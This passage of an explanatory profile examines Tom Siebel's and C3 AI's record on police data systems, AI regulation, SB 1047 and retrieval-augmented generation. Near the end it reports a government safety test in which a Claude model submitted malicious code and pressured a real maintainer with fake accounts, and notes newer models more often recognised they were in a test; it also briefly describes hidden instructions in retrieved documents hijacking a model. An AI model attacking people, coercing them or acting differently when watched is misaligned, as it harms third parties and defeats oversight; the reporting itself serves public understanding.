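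The second request was to find "extremists" in the US population. Siebel told Runtime that it came from "as senior a person as there is, almost" in the government. At EmTech he said that the senior official had handed the meeting over to a civilian adviser with a doctorate in behavioral psychology, who made the request. He named no office or administration in either version. He objected that nobody had defined "extremist", asked whether it meant white, male Christians, and told them they were talking to the wrong person. At EmTech he said a competitor would do the job "in a heartbeat". By the time of the Runtime interview, he thought the next vendor had said yes.

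Siebel is the only known source for either story, and no official has publicly confirmed them. Both flatter him and his company at a competitor's expense. Still, the background makes them believable. From 2019 the Army used an online market to match officers with units, so its leaders were interested in software for such decisions. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, the government made domestic extremism a priority. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for apparent support of Hamas, which is a search for extremists among visa holders. None of this shows that anyone asked Siebel the question, but officials do ask questions like it.

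### Project Sherlock

In January 2021 the sheriff's office of San Mateo County, where Siebel's company C3 AI has its headquarters, began testing a C3 AI system meant to combine the records of the county's police forces. The project became known as Sherlock, after the detective.

Macias (2024), the police chief of Brisbane, a small city in the county, described the old arrangement to the city council in *Authorize the Police Department to enter into a Data Sharing Memorandum*. Officers could already see other departments' records, but the process was slow because they had to search each department separately. C3 AI's software copies the records into one place, converts them to a common format and identifies which ones refer to the same person. An officer who types a name or a license plate gets a single profile. The sources include arrest and jail records, emergency calls, license plate readers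 and details of video from security and body cameras.

Deciding which records belong to the same person is the delicate step. If the software fails to connect two records of one man, the police miss information about him. If it merges the records of two men with similar names and birth dates, one man's arrests appear on the other's record.

Forbes (2025) obtained public records on the project and put its cost at $12 million over three years. At the start, Siebel wrote sections of the contract himself and hosted San Mateo officers at his offices. In 2018, more than two years before the trial, his foundation had given the county $4.5 million to refurbish a shooting range, where the sheriff's office later held a "day of fun" for its own technical staff and C3 AI's. The gift doesn't prove favoritism, but it meant the sheriff's office was buying from a past donor.

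Fourteen agencies were due to be using Sherlock by January 2025. Seven of them (Atherton, Belmont, East Palo Alto, Foster City, Menlo Park, San Bruno and South San Francisco) told Forbes they did not have a fully working product and had seen no benefit to their investigations. The sheriff's office replied that Foster City and San Bruno did have access, along with Daly City, Redwood City and the city of San Mateo. Foster City's chief said the project was still in development, and San Bruno had a limited test version.

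C3 AI's *California Law Enforcement Agencies Accelerate Investigations with Advanced Analytics* (2025) gives a more favorable account of what is evidently the same county, which it doesn't name. It claims more than 400 trained users, 1.9 million "identities" and searches that take seconds instead of days. It also reports that six of 16 agencies have been connected so far, which matches the reply from the sheriff's office if the office is counted along with the five departments it named. The two accounts differ mainly over what counts as finished, because a department can have its records in the system before its detectives get anything useful out of it.

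The figure of 1.9 million deserves more attention than the delays. The county has just over 700,000 residents, so the database holds more than two identities for each. Some will be duplicates that the software has not merged. Others must belong to people who live elsewhere. Police records cover victims, witnesses and callers as well as suspects. If the software had wrongly merged one identity in a thousand, a rate chosen only for illustration, 1,900 profiles would be wrong.

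"Let's look at the intersection of AI and criminal justice," Siebel told Runtime. "Do you want to be afraid? Go there." He feared software that predicts who will become a criminal or go to prison. Tony Pinell, a South San Francisco police captain who defends Sherlock, told the San Mateo Daily Journal that the system does not predict crime, recognize faces or conduct surveillance, and that it shows officers only what their agencies could already see. The agreement between the departments adds some protection. Officers may use the system for leads but not as the sole grounds for an arrest or a search, and they must check a record with the department that supplied it before relying on it for a warrant.

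This is a good defense against the charge of hypocrisy over prediction, because a search tool that finds a suspect's car differs from a model that scores his neighbors. Pinell's last point is weaker, because ease of access changes what the police can do. An officer who can trace someone's movements in 30 seconds instead of four days can do it out of curiosity, not just for a serious crime. NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026) reports that experts find this type of software more worrying than the license plate cameras that have drawn most of the public anger.

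Siebel told Runtime that gathering the data is "unstoppable" and that society can control only how it is used. This position is coherent, and convenient for a company that sells data gathering. It also makes the story of the extremists less reassuring, because Siebel declined only the search, and anyone searching a population for extremists first needs a joined database of that population.

San Mateo County has since turned to a competitor. On 27 January 2026 its supervisors approved an agreement worth up to $3,386,218 with Peregrine Technologies, which a former Palantir manager co-founded. Coastside Buzz's *San Mateo County Floats Pilot for Public Safety Software* (2026) reproduces a memo on the project by supervisor Ray Mueller. The memo describes much the same work as C3 AI's, for much the same agencies, with data ranging from dispatch and jail records to digital evidence, but it does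 not mention C3 AI. In April the sheriff asked for $1.9 million to cover the first 18 months, according to Coastside Buzz's *San Mateo County Signs $2M Contract with Peregrine Technologies* (2026). Peregrine's product can take in police drone footage and includes generative AI, which Pinell had said C3 AI's product did not use.

Some agencies in San Mateo County still used C3 AI's system in August 2026, according to the San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury's *Is Our Flock of ALPR Cameras Properly Tended?* (2026). The jury, a panel of citizens that examines local government, looked into the county's license plate cameras, of which there are at least 582. It found that departments often could not show that they shared the data lawfully, and that some officers gave no reason for a search beyond "Investigation". It noted that both C3 AI's and Peregrine's systems can pass data across state lines,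 but it did not investigate either.

The police application may have little future as a product because C3 AI now sells only C3 Code. A police department could use C3 Code to build its own version of Sherlock, or the kind of model that Siebel said should frighten people, without needing to ask him.

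## The laws he wants and the regulators he opposes

If Siebel's account is right, his refusal to search for "extremists" only sent the job to a competitor. A law could bind every vendor. Since 2018 he has repeatedly asked governments to regulate technology, but he believes that governments want to control their citizens and that officials cannot understand AI. He now wants courts to punish harmful uses of data and opposes having an agency inspect models.

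### From "regulate" to "no new agencies"

In a 2018 television interview, Siebel said that social media "needs to be regulated" because the industry was plainly not regulating itself. He expected regulators to force companies such as Facebook to change.

The following year, he praised the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. It gives people the right to see, correct and in many cases delete the data organizations hold on them. Siebel told Chatham House that Europe was "taking a leadership position" on social media and privacy and was not over-regulated in these areas. He thought regulating personal data was a proper job for government, but said he didn't know what the answer was.

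"If government does not regulate, we will be sorry," Siebel said on a Fortune podcast in October 2020, as Moore reported. In an interview that December, on the day C3 AI went public, he said he wanted the incoming Biden administration to set guidelines on AI ethics, regulate social media and limit how companies use personal data to train AI (Kahn, 2020, *Tom Siebel, CEO of C3.ai, discusses failure and the future*). He also urged it to put more resources into military and intelligence AI, which his company sells. He called AI ethics officers "a cop-out" because he thought chief executives, managers and boards should answer for ethics themselves.

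His tone changed once governments began writing rules for AI itself. In September 2023 he dismissed many new policies as "just kind of crazy", according to Fox Business' *CEO backs Gov. Newsom's 'unusual' executive order to study AI's risk*. He made an exception for California governor Gavin Newsom's executive order, which directed the state to study generative AI and look for good uses of it. Newsom's wife is Siebel's second cousin once removed. When the host expressed surprise that a chief executive would praise a possible future regulator, Siebel replied that the order contained "no regulation on A.I. companies". The uses he suggested for California included power distribution and fraud prevention, and C3 AI sells software for both.

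A few weeks later, he told Fortune India that the EU's draft AI law was "nearly incomprehensible" and would lead to years or decades of litigation. He still thought regulation was needed, because companies often fail to regulate themselves. By September 2024 he was urging legislators to pass laws that existing courts and the Department of Justice could enforce, saying, "We don't need new agencies" (Confino 2024, *Tom Siebel*).

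His main targets, social media and the misuse of personal data, hardly changed in those six years, but his faith in regulators did. The law he praised in London depends on regulators, because a data protection authority in each EU country investigates complaints. Ireland's authority fined Meta €1.2 billion in May 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Without such an authority, a user with a complaint would have to find a lawyer and sue Meta.

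### Offences, courts and jail

Siebel thinks nobody can stop data collection, so he wants the law to govern how the data is used. He gave one list of offences to Runtime and another, about publishing models, to Confino. He also wants an American right to be forgotten. Anyone could tell a social media company to erase their records, and if it didn't within 24 hours, its chief executive would go to jail. "You only have to do that one time and everybody will comply," he said.

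| Siebel's proposal | Whom it would mainly bind | Effect on C3 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Erase a user's records within 24 hours, or the chief executive goes to jail | Social media companies | None |
| Ban the use of data to perpetuate social bias | Lenders, employers, insurers, police | Could reach its customers and its own software |
| Ban the use of data to spread a public health hazard | Social media companies | Little |
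| Ban the use of data to interfere in democratic processes | Social media companies, political campaigns | Little |
| Ban models that could facilitate crimes | Developers of general-purpose models | Could reach C3 Code and the models it relies on |
| Ban models that collect personal information about users | Consumer apps and chatbots | Little |

Siebel asked Runtime why no law provided a right to be forgotten, but California, his home state, already had a limited version. Since January 2020, Californians have been able to ask larger businesses to delete personal information collected from them, and the businesses usually have 45 days to comply. The EU's GDPR normally allows a month. Both laws have exceptions, such as for records a company is legally required to keep.

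A 24-hour limit would be much harder to meet, because copies of a person's data often sit in backups and with other companies. A company that received a million requests a year and met 99.99% of them on time would still miss 100. Jailing its chief executive for one of them would be harsh unless prosecutors could show he had ignored the problem. Erasing someone's posts from a database also does not change a model already trained on them, and retraining a large model after every request would be impossibly expensive.

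The laws Siebel wants would mostly burden consumer platforms. As he described it, the right to be forgotten would not let a resident of San Mateo County remove a record from the police database that C3 AI built. The main exception is his proposed ban on perpetuating bias, since C3 AI has worked on credit applications for banks.

The EU's AI law, which Siebel found nearly incomprehensible, affects his company's markets more. It also restricts or bans several of the uses of AI he most fears. It classes software for credit scoring, for pricing life and health insurance and for deciding promotions as high-risk, and it requires documentation and human oversight. It bans most social scoring, and it bans predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime.

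### The case against SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill to regulate the largest AI models, those that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, such as mass casualties or an attack on critical infrastructure. The state attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen parts of the system.

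The bill would not have applied to C3 AI, which does not train models of that size, so direct self-interest does not explain Siebel's opposition. Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while the investor Marc Andreessen and the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi opposed it.

Speaking of neural networks and generative AI, Siebel told Confino that "we don't know how they work". He argued that if the scientists who build a model cannot explain it, no "government bureaucrat" can. He said a board that had to decide whether a model was safe would therefore take "approximately forever", while developers would have to wait and keep detailed logs of their training and testing. In his view, such regulation would "criminalize science".

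The office of Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored the bill, replied that no board would approve models. Developers would report their own compliance to the attorney general, and the board would approve guidance, rules for auditors and changes to the size threshold. The charge that the bill criminalized science was out of date, because legislators had removed its criminal penalties for perjury in August 2024, before Siebel spoke.

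His objection fits other proposals better. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for an agency that would license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities" (Wheeler 2023). R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* describes a related idea, which would require developers to get approval before putting a new application on the market, much as drug makers must from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Siebel told Runtime that executives who asked for regulation were "lying through their teeth", because they knew that nobody could inspect millions of algorithms a year. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 in August 2024 gives his suspicion some support, though the company said it preferred federal rules. But SB 1047 would have covered only a handful of models, rather than the millions of algorithms he described.

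The comparison with drugs also weakens his argument. The FDA judges a drug mainly by what happens to patients in trials, and it has approved some, such as lithium for mania, even though no one knew exactly how they worked. Officials can similarly learn a good deal about a model by giving it tasks and recording what it does.

Siebel's own proposal would also require such tests, because a court would need experts to test what a model can do before convicting a company of publishing one that "could facilitate crimes". The offence he proposes is also far broader than anything in SB 1047. Almost any language model can help someone write a fraudulent email, so taken literally, his proposal would outlaw the models that C3 AI's products use.

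Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not adopt Siebel's argument that officials could never assess a model, and he wrote that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

### Laws and tests since the veto

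Three states have since passed laws on the largest AI developers, and none requires anyone to explain a neural network. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, about twice C3 AI's revenue in fiscal 2026.

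Research has not stopped under SB 53. Anthropic, for example, released a new leading model in November 2026. But SB 53 only partly tests Siebel's prediction, because it is milder than the bill he opposed and requires no outside audits. Illinois will provide a better test. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that in July 2026 the state became the first to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. If those audits delay new models for months, Siebel's fear of slow review will look more reasonable.

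Government testers have shown that they can learn important things about models they can't explain. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the rate of attacks did not fall. Its staff published the findings about three months later, in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

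The experiment ruled out the reassuring explanation that the model attacked only because it thought the target was fictional, without anyone having to trace the calculations inside the network. But Siebel is right that tests cannot guarantee safety. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, a tester who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it, while customers who run ten million will encounter it about 1,000 times. The British testers also found that newer Claude models attacked less but more often remarked that they were in a test, which makes it harder to know how they would behave outside one.

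Siebel's preferred remedy, the courts, is now being tested. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The suit came four months after the attack, and a judgment will take longer. To show that a company should have foreseen a danger, a plaintiff needs evidence of what the company tested and knew. The logs that Siebel considered a burden on research would supply that evidence, so the courts would work better with some of the rules he opposed.

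### Selling models that nobody can explain

If nobody can tell whether a neural network is safe, neither can C3 AI's customers. In 2019 Siebel considered deep learning unusable for most commercial purposes because it is opaque. In April 2023 he told SiliconANGLE that large language models were also "unexplainable", and he expected "some real problems" wherever they dealt with people. C3 AI had announced its own language-model products earlier that year.

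His solution is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Gordon and Murray reported in March 2024 that he expected it to solve six problems soon: random responses, untraceable answers, a lack of data controls, cyber risk, exposure of intellectual property and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). They disclosed in their newsletter that C3 AI was a partner of *Fortune*, and they cited no independent test.

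Siebel suggested using generative AI in state call centers that answer questions about health insurance. He told Runtime that an average call lasted 41 minutes, 39 of them on hold, and that probably 80% of the answers were wrong. With generative AI, he said, an agent could give the right answer in two minutes. By his figures, callers already spent only two minutes off hold, so quicker answers would do little to shorten the wait. Any large gain would have to come from more accurate answers, which would spare people a second call.

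In a hypothetical example of the method, a mother calls in June to ask whether her son, who turned 26 in March, is still on her insurance plan. Under the rulebook's general rule, children can stay on a parent's plan until they turn 26, but an exception many pages later extends coverage to 31 December of that year. The rulebook also has a page on dental fees.

Before anyone calls, a program turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Real systems use hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. The general rule becomes (0.8, 0.6), the exception (0, 1) and the page on dental fees (1, 0). When the mother calls, the program turns her question into (0.6, 0.8). It then scores each passage by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. The general rule scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, the exception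 0.80 and the dental page 0.60.

The program gives the language model the question and the highest-scoring passages, and tells it to answer only from those passages and cite them. If the program supplies the top two, the model can answer that the son is covered until 31 December. If it supplies only the top one, the model will probably answer that his coverage ended in March, and it will cite a real rule in support.

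Retrieval helps most by letting the agent open the cited passage and check it, but it does not eliminate invented answers. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested commercial legal research tools that used retrieval and found that they hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. Newer models probably do better, but they still depend on the search finding the right passage.

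The other four problems need separate work. Answers can still vary between attempts because the language model writes the text. A company can keep confidential files from the wrong employees only if the search program checks each user's permissions. If an outside firm runs the model, the company sends that firm every passage the search selects. Cyber risk can increase, because an attacker can hide instructions in a document and the model may follow them when the search retrieves that document.

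A passage cited by a language model serves some of the same purpose as Siebel's "evidence package" for a credit score, because it gives a person something to check. This works when the answer is already written down. No document records whether a particular applicant will repay a loan, so a model that predicts repayment remains as opaque as before.

The method is also of limited help with C3 Code, because a correct citation to a security manual does not show that the finished application keeps intruders out. The customer has to test the application, and so judges it by its behavior even though nobody can explain the models that produced it. Siebel told Confino that government agencies had no way to do this.

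### Warning signs in 2026

Siebel gave almost no warnings in his Hoover Institution interview with Condoleezza Rice, who thanked him for supporting the institution. He described cheaper government benefits and language models on billions of phones that could tell people in their own language how to drill a well or handle a breech birth. He predicted "unimaginable and magical" prosperity. He came closest to a warning when he briefly mentioned the "demons" in other people's talk about more speculative kinds of AI.

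The program celebrated American enterprise, which partly explains his cheerful tone, but Rice had asked him directly about dangers. He spoke at greater length about government, praising the country's founders for limiting it and saying that the American experiment was about "keeping government in its place". This fits his long-standing distrust of officials, and it is an argument against state surveillance as much as against new agencies. But it leaves open who would enforce the limits he once wanted on companies. In his interview with Runtime he had called privacy "a fundamental human right" and asked why no laws enforced it, but he did not raise that question with Rice.
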